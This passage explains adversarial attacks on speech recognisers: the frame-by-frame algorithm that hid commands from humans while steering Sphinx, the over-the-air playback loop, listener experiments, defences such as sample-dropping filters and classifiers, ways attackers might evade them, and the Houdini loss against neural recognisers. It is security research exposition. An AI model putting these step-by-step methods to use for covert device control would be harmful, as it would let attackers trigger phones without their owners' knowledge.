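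Speed alone, however, cannot explain why the Sphinx commands were so hard to understand. The finished version of "okay google, take a picture" had 101 frames and lasted about a second. The phrase has eight syllables, so its rate was much closer to the one at which listeners understood almost everything. It also has 17 phonemes in the usual pronunciation, or nearly six frames per phoneme rather than four. Most of the effect must therefore come from the freedom to choose unusual spectra, or from the combination of unusual spectra and speed. The sentences in the speed experiments still sounded like speech, and listeners may cope less well with a fast pace when the sound also resembles noise.

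### Choosing the best next frame

To steer Sphinx towards the right states, the program has to give each frame a high score. Because a state's eight bell curves overlap little, the closest one contributes almost all of the GMM's score. Carlini and colleagues therefore aim at one curve at a time. For a given choice of curves, the logarithm of the score for the whole sound has this form:

log score = constant − Σ (over frames) Σ (over 39 dimensions) (y − μ)² / 2σ²

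Here y is the value that the sound produces, μ is the centre of the chosen curve in that dimension and σ is its spread. (This is the standard formula for bell curves; the version printed in the paper scales the terms differently and contains sign errors.) Maximising the score means minimising a weighted sum of squares, with smaller weights where Sphinx's model allows for more variation. Missing the centre by 2 lowers the score by 2 points where the spread is 1, but by only 0.125 points where the spread is 4.

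Because the 39 numbers come from the 13 coefficients by subtraction alone, this is a linear least-squares problem, and standard linear algebra can find the coefficients that give the smallest possible sum of squared errors. Some error will remain, since each frame adds 39 targets but only 13 coefficients to adjust.

The program builds the command one frame at a time, choosing the best next frame given those already fixed, to keep the score high throughout. Carlini and colleagues chose this over solving for all the frames together because Sphinx keeps only about 100 paths after each frame. A sound could have the best score by the end of the phrase but rank 101st partway through, in which case Sphinx would discard the correct path before the phrase ended.

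Working frame by frame also makes it practical to try all eight curves of a state. A sound of 101 frames has 8¹⁰¹ possible combinations of curves, a 92-digit number and far too many for a program to test. Testing the eight curves separately for each frame takes only 808 small calculations.

The complete algorithm runs as follows:

1. Look up the phonemes of the phrase in the dictionary and write out the corresponding HMM states, repeating states where a phoneme should last more than three frames.
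2. Take the next state in the list. The centres of its eight curves are eight candidate targets, each a list of 39 numbers.
3. For each candidate, use least squares to find the upcoming coefficients that come closest to it, given the coefficients of all the frames so far and the targets already chosen.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest error. Its solution supplies the 13 coefficients to aim for in the next frame.
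5. Use gradient descent to find 160 new samples that, together with the last 250 samples of the previous frame, produce these coefficients as closely as possible.
6. Compute the coefficients that the new frame really has, add them to the record, and return to step 2 until no states are left.

In the third step, the program solves for six future lists of coefficients, 78 unknown numbers in all, because the estimates of change depend on frames that do not exist yet. It uses only the next list and recalculates the others when it reaches them. The paper's detailed description uses plain least squares here and omits the weights, although dividing each equation by the spread of its curve would restore them.

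For the fifth step, the group used the Newton conjugate-gradient method, which is related to simple gradient descent but is faster and also accounts for how the slope changes. They derived formulas for the derivatives in advance instead of estimating them by testing small changes to the samples.

The sixth step prevents errors from accumulating. Gradient descent sometimes cannot reach the 13 target coefficients, partly because 250 of the frame's samples are already fixed. If the program treated the targets as reached, its estimates of change would be wrong for the next few frames. It records the coefficients it actually reached so that it can choose later frames that compensate.

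If Sphinx failed to recognise the result, the group lengthened some of the phonemes and tried again. In the transcriptions they listed, Sphinx often dropped short words. Only two of the 15 results for "okay google, take a picture" contained the whole phrase. Six were missing the "a", and five read "okay google picture". Of the 16 results for "okay google, text 12345", ten lacked the "two". Short words occupy so few frames that leaving them out may barely lower a path's score. Sphinx also often wrote "two" for "to" and "for" for "four", which sound the same, because it had no information about which words usually occur together.

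With phoneme lengths adjusted to these results, Sphinx correctly recognised more than 90% of the generated phrases when it received them as files.

### From a file to a loudspeaker

Carlini and colleagues wanted an attack that worked over the air, but Sphinx could not correctly transcribe the same sounds when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them. They knew of no comparable attack on image classifiers, which would require a physical object that looks harmless but that a classifier mislabels in a photograph. They had to make three additions to the algorithm before playback worked.

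The first dealt with spikes, the very large, sudden peaks that gradient descent often produced in the waveform. A loudspeaker cannot reproduce them because its membrane cannot move fast enough. The paper does not explain where they came from, but Sphinx may have contributed by fading out the end of each frame. The program has to put its new samples there, so they may need to be large to have enough effect.

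To discourage spikes, the group added a penalty for large second derivatives, which measure how sharply the waveform bends. The second derivative is roughly the next sample minus twice the current one plus the previous one. A steady rise of 10, 20, 30 gives 30 − 40 + 10 = 0 and adds no penalty, while an isolated peak of 0, 100, 0 gives −200 and adds a large one. With the penalty, gradient descent moves towards samples that both match the target coefficients and form a reasonably smooth wave.

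The recorded waveform still differed considerably from the file, so the group next tried to predict the difference. They played one minute of audio through the loudspeaker, recorded it, and compared the two versions frame by frame. (The paper gives the length as one minute and also as 16 million samples, which at 16,000 samples a second would be nearly 17 minutes.) The group looked for adjusted versions Â, B̂ and Ĉ of the matrices in Sphinx's MFCC equation. Applied to the played frame x, these had to give nearly the same coefficients as Sphinx computes from the recorded frame y:

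C log(B ‖Ay‖²) ≈ Ĉ log(B̂ ‖Âx‖²)

With these matrices, the program could estimate from a file which coefficients Sphinx would obtain after playback and aim for the right ones. The predictions helped but were not accurate enough for recognition. The formula predicts each recorded frame from a single played frame, so it cannot account for echoes, which carry sound over from earlier frames. The group had made the training recordings in a large room to minimise echoes.

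The last addition was to measure the effect of playback instead of predicting it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the coefficients before and after playback were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 for the important ones. If the equipment shifts the coefficients only a little, and in much the same way each time, an attacker can correct for the shift by adjusting the target. The program computed a frame, played it, recorded it and measured the coefficients. Then it changed its target by the size of the error and computed the frame again. For example, if a coefficient should be 5 but is 4 after playback, the program sets the target to 6 in the next round.

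The program repeated this loop 50 times for each frame and kept the version with the smallest error. It also discarded recordings with too much background noise. The error in the recorded coefficients fell considerably over the rounds, and Sphinx could finally recognise the command when it was played through a loudspeaker.

Producing "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours, or about 19 minutes for each hundredth of a second of sound, but unlike the black-box attack, the process needed no human help. Carlini and colleagues argue that the time is acceptable because the attacker has to generate the file only once and can then play it through the same loudspeaker as often as they like.

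### How Sphinx and human listeners responded

For the playback test, the group placed a microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker in an isolated room with almost no background noise. They played the finished command 100 times, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times.

This figure measures how reliably one sound works. It does not show how often the method succeeds with new commands, because the group reports no such series of plays for the other two, "okay google, text 12345" and "okay google, browse to evil.com". The group also doesn't report how often Sphinx would have recognised a person saying the same phrases in the same room. The coefficients of repeated recordings had a correlation of more than 99%, so the sound that reached Sphinx hardly varied between plays. If such small differences caused the 18 failures, the command must have been close to the limit of what Sphinx could recognise.

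Listeners found these commands much harder to understand than those in the attack on Google. Mechanical Turk workers again transcribed the commands, and four of the authors judged the transcriptions by their meaning. They accepted only one of 377 transcriptions of the hidden commands, compared with 230 of 310 (74%) for naturally spoken phrases.

No worker got more than half of the words right, and 75% of the transcriptions had no word in common with the command. All three commands began with the well-known phrase "okay google", but its familiarity evidently helped listeners very little.

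The result is somewhat less extreme when answers are scored by phonemes, as in the black-box test. By that measure 37 of 377 answers passed, or about 10%, compared with 297 of 310 for natural speech. A few listeners thus wrote down something that sounded like the command, but almost none worked out what it meant.

A separate test examined whether people would recognise a hidden command as speech. Workers heard a recording with a hidden command between two phrases of natural human speech. They transcribed the natural phrases with 80% accuracy, but only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe the hidden command. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most workers did not believe it was speech.

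That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result. Some workers may have suspected that the noise contained words and left it out because they could not understand any. Clear speech on either side could also have made the middle part seem less like speech than it would have on its own. Even so, the test addresses a question the transcription tasks left open.

### What tied the attack to its target

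The calculation depends heavily on the type of recogniser. It uses the centres of the bell curves as targets, and it can find the best coefficients by least squares only because the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance. A neural network has no list of centres. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that Sphinx was a traditional system. Google had stopped using GMMs four years earlier. Parts of the method, including gradient descent on the samples and the playback loop, could carry over to an attack on a neural recogniser, but that attack would need a new way to choose its targets.

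The playback loop also fitted the command to specific equipment, because the program corrected for everything between the file and the recording, including the loudspeaker, the microphone, their positions and the room. An attacker who controls the loudspeaker in a lift could prepare a command for it, but would not usually know which phone a passenger is carrying or where it is. The group did not test the finished command with a second microphone or from another position. In the slides for their talk, Carlini and colleagues list the lack of background noise and echo as limitations. They describe the black-box attack as the practical one, which tolerates both but is easier for people to understand. Abdullah and colleagues later criticised such white-box attacks mainly for depending on a particular model and particular equipment.

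The finished commands sounded like white noise. A listener would probably not recognise them as speech, but could easily notice an unexplained hiss half a metre from a phone. The commands sounded this way because the program searched for samples that led Sphinx through the right states, with a penalty for spikes, but did not favour sounds that people would consider normal.

Carlini and colleagues left two questions to future research. One was whether white-box attacks could work on recurrent neural networks, which recognisers were increasingly using. The other was whether a hidden command could be disguised as music or some other harmless sound. Music would be a harder target than noise, because the attacker would have to preserve the melody while still getting the recogniser to detect the command.

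## Were the hidden commands hidden? Tests with listeners and detectors

Carlini and colleagues claimed that people could not understand the Sphinx commands, based mainly on listeners' transcriptions, one in 377 of which their judges accepted. Lepori and Firestone (2022) dispute that inference in *Can You Hear Me Now?*. They argue that people often perceive more of a sound than they can write down, and they tested this with easier tasks than transcription.

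### What a transcription can miss

A recogniser's output shows exactly how it transcribed a recording. Human perception is harder to measure, because people know things they cannot put into words. Lepori and Firestone give examples from earlier research. People who cannot predict the path of a ball released from a swinging pendulum may still put a cup in the right place to catch it. Some patients blinded by brain damage cannot say how a line in front of them is tilted, but answer correctly when asked to choose between horizontal and vertical.

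Listeners transcribing a clip may leave the answer blank if they decide that one word out of six, or a sound that might have been a voice, isn't worth writing down. But even that much can be enough to alert a phone's owner. Someone who makes out only "911" has a good idea of what the phone is about to do, and someone who merely suspects that a noise contained speech can check the phone.

The 2016 results already contained a hint of this, since about 10% of the answers passed when Carlini's group scored them by sound instead of meaning. Lepori and Firestone accept that a better way of scoring transcriptions might reveal more understanding. They instead gave listeners two possible answers and tested whether the listeners picked the right one more than half the time.

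### Five experiments with forced choices

All the clips came from the program that had produced the Sphinx commands, which Carlini shared with Lepori and Firestone. They used the version without the corrections for loudspeaker playback, to make the clips as hard to understand as possible. For each experiment, they recruited 100 new people on Mechanical Turk and excluded those who failed attention checks or did not finish. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, and all the results remained statistically significant when they put the excluded people back in.

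| Experiment | Clips | Task | Listeners analysed | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 phrases, each played forwards and backwards | Say which of the two versions contains English | 56 | 70.6% |
| 2 | The same 108 clips, one at a time | Say whether the clip is speech | 83 | 62.2% |
| 3 | 20 phrases without their last word | Choose the missing word from two | 70 | 67.6% |
| 4 | As in 3, but the two words appear only after the clip | Choose the missing word from two | 77 | 67.8% |
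| 5 | 20 arithmetic problems | Choose the answer from two | 80 | 64.6% |

The phrases in the first experiment were idioms, famous quotations and familiar sequences, such as the numbers from one to twelve. Playing a clip backwards preserves its length, loudness and mix of frequencies but ruins the order of speech sounds. Listeners did better than chance on 51 of the 54 phrases. The overall figure of 70.6% may be a little high, since a repeat gave 63.8%. The repeat had clearer instructions, which led to fewer exclusions.

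Listeners could succeed at this task by picking the clip that seemed slightly more speech-like, even if neither sounded like speech to them. The second experiment therefore presented clips one at a time. Listeners called 63.0% of the forward clips speech, but also 38.5% of the backward ones. They thus failed to identify more than a third of the hidden commands as speech, even though they knew that half the clips contained English.

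Neither experiment shows that listeners understood any words. Natural sounds tend to start abruptly and fade slowly, while reversed sounds do the opposite, so listeners might have used that cue alone. In the third experiment, Lepori and Firestone removed the last word from phrases such as "It is no use crying over spilled milk" and offered listeners a choice between the right word and one from another phrase, such as "medicine". To choose "milk", a listener had to recognise at least one telling word, such as "crying".

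A listener who understands nothing still gets half the answers right by guessing, so 67.6% correct overstates how often listeners understood something. On a rough model in which they know the answer in a share p of the trials and guess at random in the rest, they are correct in p + (1 − p)/2 of them. A result of 67.6% then gives a p of about 35%, or roughly one trial in three. Even this overstates how well people understand such commands in general, because the 20 phrases were the ones that listeners had most often classified correctly in the second experiment.

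Seeing "medicine" on the screen might also have helped people hear "laughter is the best" when they replayed the clip. In the fourth experiment, the two words appeared only after the clip had finished. Accuracy hardly changed, and it was 69.8% in trials where the listener chose not to replay the clip. These trials may have been easier, since people could replay whatever they had not understood, but they show that listeners could pick up words before they had any hint of what to listen for.

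The arithmetic task was more demanding. Each problem consisted of two digits and either "plus" or "minus", as in "six minus two", and listeners chose between the right answer and a random wrong one. A listener who heard only "plus" could gain a little by choosing the larger answer, because additions tend to have larger answers. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials in which this strategy would give the wrong answer, and found that listeners still got 67.8% right.

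They conclude that listeners must have understood every word, which is slightly too strong. Someone who hears "six" and "two" but misses the word between them knows that the answer is four or eight, and usually only one of those is among the answers offered. Even so, a listener needed both digits, which are most of the message. The task was also easier than transcription because people knew that they would hear only digits and two other words, though that still left 110 possible problems.

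The pair then checked that their clips were as hard to transcribe as the originals by asking new listeners to write down what they heard in one clip from each experiment. Listeners who heard the clips once transcribed 0.6% of the hidden versions correctly, compared with 97% of the clean versions. Another group could replay the clips as often as they liked and got none of the hidden versions right. This check supports the pair's argument better than any one of the five experiments, because it shows that people can completely fail to transcribe this kind of sound and still extract information from it.

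### Which commands the results cover

Every clip in the 2022 experiments came from the method that targets Sphinx, although the paper's introduction describes the audio mangler used against Google. Lepori and Firestone made new clips instead of reusing the 2016 commands, and they do not report testing whether Sphinx recognised each one. The program does not always produce a working command at the first attempt, so some of the clips may not have worked on Sphinx.

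They partly closed this gap by repeating the first experiment with the five Sphinx clips that Carlini's group had published. The 83 listeners answered correctly 68.9% of the time. People can therefore tell that the original commands contain speech, at least when comparing them with reversed copies. The evidence that people understand some of the words comes only from the new clips.

Lepori and Firestone left the distorted commands from the attack on Google out of their study because listeners already found them easier, and a forced choice would very probably confirm that. People had understood 41% of the 2016 versions without any help, so the claim that people hear only noise was never plausible for these commands.

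### What a bystander would notice

The forced-choice tasks gave listeners advantages that a bystander would not have in a real attack. Participants chose between two possible meanings, knew that the clips might contain English, paid attention and could usually replay the clips.

Whether a person reports hearing speech depends on how much the sound resembles speech to them and how much evidence they want before saying so. Psychologists like to have listeners choose between two clips because this largely removes the second factor, but that factor matters a great deal for security. Half the clips in the second experiment contained speech, while the odd noises people hear from loudspeakers and machines almost never do. Someone with no reason to expect a voice will probably dismiss a faint resemblance that a participant would act on.

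The older tests come closer to a real attack in this respect, especially the one in which only 24% of workers tried to transcribe a hidden command placed between two spoken phrases. But those workers were listening for words, wearing headphones or sitting at a computer, so a busy bystander might notice even less.

Expectations can also work against the attacker. A phone owner who has read about hidden commands knows roughly which words to listen for, because phones respond to requests to call, text or open something. Lepori and Firestone compare this limited range of requests with the small vocabulary of their arithmetic task.

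A failed transcription shows that listeners could not report the words under the test conditions, but they may still have heard some words or recognised the sound as speech. An above-chance score in a forced choice shows that some information reached the listeners. However, a score of 62% or 68% over many clips is weak evidence of whether one person would notice one command, even if the score is statistically significant, because with enough listeners even a very slight advantage over chance becomes significant.

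Neither group tested whether the commands would stay hidden from unsuspecting listeners, which is what matters to an attacker. To test this, researchers would have to play a command once to people who are doing something else and do not know what the experiment is about, see whether anyone looks at the phone, and ask afterwards what they thought the noise was. On the existing evidence, the Sphinx commands were very hard to understand but still sounded somewhat like speech, so "unintelligible" describes them better than "noise".

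### Alerting and questioning the owner

An owner who misses a hidden command might still notice an alert from the phone. Carlini and colleagues considered having devices beep, vibrate or flash a light whenever they accept a voice command. These alerts are easy to add, but they only help if the owner is nearby and can still undo the action. Earlier studies had also found that people often ignore security warnings. The group did not test alerts on users, but saw little reason to think people would pay more attention to them.

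Such an alert could be more useful when the listener has also half heard the command. A person who dismissed a strange hiss may reconsider it if the phone beeps a moment later, which would make them more like a participant in a forced-choice task. No experiment has tested this with the 2016 commands, so it remains a guess.

An attacker could drown out the beep with a loud noise, at the risk of startling people. The group also examined a subtler method, cancelling the beep by playing the same tone with its peaks where the beep has troughs. This is easy at one point in space, but a listener has two ears, and the tones must cancel at both. In a simplified model, the attacker's loudspeaker must therefore be on a curve where the difference between its distances to the two ears is the same as the phone's. If the phone also uses its microphone to check that its own beep is audible, only one position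 is left.

The group calculates that removing 90% of the beep would require timing accurate to within 3% of a cycle. For a 1,000 Hz tone, they say, the attacker would have to position the speaker to within three inches. But a sound wave at that frequency is about 34 centimetres long, so 3% of it is about one centimetre, and the task is harder than they claim. Any movement of the owner's head would also spoil the cancellation.

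The device could ask the owner to confirm a command instead of announcing it. A fixed phrase such as "yes, go ahead" would be useless, because the attacker can hide that as well. The confirmation has to depend on something unpredictable, so Carlini and colleagues looked at audio CAPTCHAs, spoken puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers.

The researchers collected 50 audio CAPTCHAs from each of two services. Google's reCaptcha played five random digits over about ten seconds, and NLP Captcha played four or five letters and digits in about three. The researchers split each recording into segments and sent them to Google's speech recogniser, which transcribed more than two thirds of the reCaptcha puzzles and more than half of the NLP Captcha puzzles perfectly. For each service, about 80% of the answers had errors in at most 30% of the characters, and reCaptcha accepted nearly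 correct answers because people also found the puzzles difficult.

These results show that the puzzles of 2016 could not be used to distinguish people from computers, but they would still have stopped some attacks. A command in an online video is recorded before the puzzle is set, so it can only include a guess, and a guess at five random digits has a one in 100,000 chance of being right. To solve the puzzle, an attacker needs a microphone near the victim, a recogniser that works within seconds and a way to play the answer. The larger obstacle to using this defence is that few people would solve a puzzle every time they set an alarm, so Carlini and colleagues suggest reserving the puzzles for commands that are harmful or hard to undo.

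They also discussed speaker recognition, which accepts commands only from the owner's voice. It suits a personal phone better than a shared device or a public kiosk, and it sometimes rejects the owner. Other researchers had imitated a known voice from as little as ten minutes of recordings. The group left open whether a hidden command could also imitate the owner.

### Degrading the sound and detecting the command

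The other two defences do not involve the owner. One assumes that a hidden command contains barely enough information for the recogniser and ordinary speech contains more than enough, so a little damage should make only the hidden command fail. Carlini and colleagues built a filter that keeps a random selection of a recording's samples and deletes the rest. Their recordings had 22,050 samples a second, so a filter that keeps 92% removes 1,764 samples a second.

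They tested it with Google's recogniser on 16,440 recordings of ordinary sentences and 27,589 distorted ones.

| Samples kept | Distorted recordings transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.74% | None |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06 points |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35 points |

The filter works in that it affects the distorted recordings far more than the ordinary ones. The group's recommended setting reduces the number of successful commands by just over a third. Keeping 80% stops more than four fifths of them, but the group calls the effect on ordinary speech probably unacceptable. These figures do not fit the group's summary that a well-tuned filter permits normal speech while "effectively eliminating hidden voice commands".

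These numbers could also make the filter look worse than it is. Nobody selected the 27,589 recordings by ear, so many may have been easy to understand. If the recordings that survived the filter were mostly the clearest ones, the filter removed a larger share of the commands that would have fooled a listener. The experiment did not measure this.

The last defence is a classifier that labels a recording as ordinary speech or a hidden command. It uses the average and variation of simple properties of the sound, such as its energy, how often the waveform crosses zero, where the middle of its spectrum lies and its MFCCs. Logistic regression combines these values in a weighted sum and converts the sum into a probability.

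Carlini and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary and distorted sentences with added background noise. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The classifier caught 99.8% of the distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the ordinary ones. On a phone that receives 20 commands a day, that would mean about one false alarm every 25 days.

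The 99.8% applies to commands made by the same program, and from the same collection of sentences, as those in the training data. The group also tested the classifier on unfamiliar material. It wrongly rejected only 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with various accents, but it caught only 69.3% of 51 Sphinx commands, a kind of hidden command that was not in its training data. Nobody had designed these commands to avoid the classifier. Including Sphinx commands in the training would probably have raised the figure, but a defender cannot train on a method that nobody has published yet.

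### Attackers who know about the defence

All these commands were made before the defences, or at least without taking them into account. The percentages show how often a defence stops a typical command, but an attacker needs only one that gets through and can test candidates in advance. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof their defences are secure and that an attacker may be able to build commands that withstand them.

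An attacker could prepare for the filter by running each candidate command through a copy of it many times and keeping only those that the recogniser still understands. Carlini and colleagues point out that the random choice of samples makes this harder, because the attacker cannot know in advance which ones will disappear. But the randomness also gives the attacker a new chance with every repetition. If a command survives the filter half the time and the plays are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three plays, though bystanders would hear the noise three times.

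An attacker with a copy of the classifier's weights can calculate how each property of the sound affects the classifier's output. The program that attacked Sphinx already penalised spikes, and a second penalty could discourage sounds that the classifier would reject. An attacker without the weights could still submit variations and see which ones the device accepts.

Either approach could fail. A command that survives the loss of samples may have to keep more of the original speech, and one that passes as ordinary speech may have to sound more like it, so people might find both easier to understand. A defence would then be useful even if attackers could get past it, because their commands would be less well hidden. Testing this would require attacking the recogniser and the defence together, then playing the successful commands to listeners. Carlini and colleagues left the design of such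 commands to future research, and expected attackers to keep an advantage for as long as people and machines process speech differently.

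## Houdini and the first gradient attacks on neural recognisers, 2017

By 2017, anyone who wanted to fool a neural network that classified images could follow a simple recipe. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe it as the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had developed to compute perturbations cheaply:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

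Here x is the image, y its correct label and J the loss that training minimises. The gradient ∇ₓ J contains one derivative for each pixel, whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Later versions take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

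The attack on Sphinx offered no way to choose targets for a neural recogniser, so several groups tried to adapt the gradient attacks used on image classifiers to speech.

### From one label to a whole sentence

A speech recogniser outputs a text of any length, which can be wrong in one word or in all of them, whereas an image classifier picks a single label that is either right or wrong. Word error rate measures how much of the text is wrong, but an attacker cannot follow its gradient. Suppose a recogniser gives "bank" a probability of 0.60 and "band" 0.40, and a small change to the sound shifts these to 0.55 and 0.45. The output is still "bank", so the error rate is unchanged and its derivative is zero. When "band" overtakes "bank", the error rate jumps and its derivative is undefined.

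The obvious substitute is the training loss, which for many neural recognisers is CTC. It has a derivative everywhere, but the correct text can lose a lot of probability and still be the best candidate. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) point out in *Houdini* that nobody had shown that raising the CTC loss must also raise the word error rate, so an attacker could only hope that the two were closely related.

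### Perturbing features or perturbing samples

Feature extraction was a separate difficulty because it lies between the waveform and the network. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) considered gradient methods not directly applicable to recognisers that use MFCCs, so they used a genetic algorithm, which searches without derivatives. However, Carlini and colleagues had already computed derivatives through MFCCs in 2016, so using gradients was inconvenient but possible.

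In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition* (2017), Dan Iter, Jade Huang and Mike Jermann took another approach, perturbing a recording's features and then turning them back into sound. The features were MFCCs, according to Gong and Poellabauer's *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017). *Adversarial Audio* (2019) adds that the perturbation came from the fast gradient sign method and that listeners could hear loud noise.

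Much of the damage comes from rebuilding the audio. Gong and Poellabauer rebuilt clips without adding any perturbation and asked ten people to judge them alongside other clips, five of each kind.

| Clips | Emotion correct | Gender correct | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from MFCCs, no perturbation | 84% | 58% | 6% |
| Waveform with Gong and Poellabauer's perturbation | 100% | 98% | 100% |
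| Waveform with white noise at the same level | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Listeners could barely tell men from women in the rebuilt clips, probably because MFCCs discard most of the pitch information, an important cue to a speaker's sex. The 2015 attack on Google's recogniser was meant to produce sound that no longer resembled a voice, but losing pitch is a serious handicap for an attacker who wants a recording to seem unchanged.

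Gong and Poellabauer perturbed the audio samples directly, rather than features computed from them. They attacked networks that took a raw waveform and classified the speaker as male or female, as sad or angry, or as one of four people, not networks that transcribed speech. Because each of these tasks has a single label per recording, the method used to attack image classifiers worked without a new loss function.

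They also explain why tiny changes to a waveform can have a large effect. If a neuron adds up n samples, with weights of average size m, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight changes the sum by ε·m·n. Their clips lasted six seconds, or 96,000 samples. With an average weight of 0.001 and an ε of 0.02, the sum changes by 1.92. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change it by only about 0.006. (No neuron in the first layer of their networks sees the whole clip, so in practice the effect has to build up over several layers.)

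Gong and Poellabauer's method failed at first because gradients vanished in their main target, WaveRNN. This recurrent network processes the clip in order and produces its output at the end, so each sample's influence on the output passes through every later step, and the gradient tends to shrink at each one. The derivatives were close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so the attack could work properly only on the end of the clip. Gong and Poellabauer then trained a second network without recurrent layers, WaveCNN, computed the perturbations on it, and tested them on both networks.

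| Task | ε | WaveCNN error, before and after | WaveRNN error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% |

Random guessing would give an error of 50% in the first two tasks and 75% in the third. Oddly, the perturbations harmed WaveRNN more than the network Gong and Poellabauer had used to compute them. The two networks' early layers share the same design, and they suspect this is one reason the attack also worked on WaveRNN.

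The samples ran from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.02 is a relative distortion of about −28 decibels for a clip that fills the range. Listeners called all of these clips natural, but they said the same of clips with white noise. The test therefore shows that listeners accepted some noise, which they may well have heard.

Vanishing gradients should be less of a problem in attacks on recognisers. Gong and Poellabauer's derivation assumes one output for the whole clip, but a CTC network has an output for every frame, so each part of the recording lies close to outputs that depend on it.

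### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues, who worked at Facebook and Bar-Ilan University, wanted a loss that had a gradient but stayed close to the word error rate. For a recording x, the network gives each possible text a score g, and the decoder outputs the text with the highest score. Let y be the correct transcript, ŷ another text and ℓ(ŷ, y) the task loss, the measure that matters to users. In speech this is the word error rate of ŷ. The Houdini loss is

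L = Pr(γ > δ) · ℓ(ŷ, y), where δ = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)

The noise γ is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The margin δ is the correct text's score minus its rival's. The first factor is the probability that adding γ to the rival's score would lift it above the correct text's. This probability is small when the correct text is far ahead, one half when the scores are equal, and close to one when the rival is far ahead. The second factor measures how bad it would be for the recogniser to output the rival.

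The older probit loss adds noise to all the network's parameters and averages the task loss over the results. According to Cisse and colleagues, this takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network for every step. Houdini needs only one run because it applies the noise to a single difference between scores, where a formula gives the noise's average effect.

Since a probability cannot exceed one, L cannot exceed ℓ(ŷ, y). If ŷ is the recogniser's actual output, L is therefore a lower bound on its word error rate, and raising L above a certain value guarantees that the error rate is also above that value. The output has the highest score by definition, so δ is zero or negative, the probability is at least one half, and L is at least half the error rate.

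The guarantee that L is a lower bound on the error rate doesn't help at the start of an attack. If the recogniser transcribes the recording correctly, ŷ equals y, so the task loss is zero and there is no gradient to follow. The attacker has to choose a transcription that the recogniser does not yet output, such as the one with the second-highest score. Until the recogniser outputs that transcription, L is above zero while the real error rate is zero, so L is not a lower bound.

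The gradient follows from the formula for the bell curve. When the correct text's score rises slightly, L changes at the rate −C·e^(−δ²/2)·ℓ(ŷ, y), where C is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For the rival's score the rate is the same with a plus sign, and for all other texts it is zero. Backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards through a network's layers, carries these two numbers to the input:

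∇ₓL = C · e^(−δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · (∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y))

The word error rate appears here as an ordinary number, so it no longer needs a derivative. All the derivatives come from the scores.

Suppose the correct transcript is "call the bank now" and the rival is "call the band". The rival has one wrong word and one missing word out of four, an error rate of 0.5. If no other text comes close, an attack might proceed like this:

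| Score of correct text | Score of rival | Margin δ | Pr(γ > δ) | Houdini loss | Real word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The real error rate rises in a single jump, while the Houdini loss rises steadily towards it. In the first row, C·e^(−δ²/2)·ℓ is about 0.18. If raising one input value by a unit would raise the rival text's score by 0.1 and lower the correct text's score by 0.3, the derivative of the loss for that value is 0.18 × (0.1 + 0.3), or about 0.07. Because the derivative is positive, the attacker raises the value.

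### The experiment on LibriSpeech

Cisse's group attacked a network modelled on DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers, seven bidirectional recurrent layers and one final layer. They had trained it with the CTC loss, and its word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, was 12% without a language model. They attacked all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set, once with the CTC loss and once with Houdini, using "Forty Two" as the rival text for every recording.

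The attack with the CTC loss gave these results. Character error rate is calculated like word error rate, but with letters instead of words.

| Limit on the change, ε | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 9.3% |

Houdini raised the word and character error rates further than the CTC attack did at all four levels. At the smallest level, its word error rate was about 46%, 2.3 times that of the CTC attack, and its character error rate was about 4.5%, 1.8 times that of the CTC attack.

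The word and character error rates seem inconsistent. A wrong word normally contains at least one wrong letter, and English words average four or five letters plus a space, so a word error rate of 20% should mean a character error rate of nearly 4%, but the reported rate is 2.5%. Cisse and colleagues do not explain how they averaged the figures. Still, many of the wrong words were probably only slightly misspelled. A recogniser with a language model might have corrected some of them, so the word error rates may overstate how much of the meaning the attack destroyed.

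It is also unclear how much of Houdini's advantage came from using the word error rate. Cisse and colleagues limited the largest change to any input value, and they state that the attack step for this kind of limit uses only the sign of the gradient. In the formula for ∇ₓL, the word error rate and the exponential are positive numbers that multiply every derivative equally, so they don't change its sign. With "Forty Two" fixed as the rival, the attacker would take the same step whatever the error rate was. The remaining difference from the CTC attack is that Houdini also pushes the output towards the rival, whereas CTC only pushes it away from the correct text.

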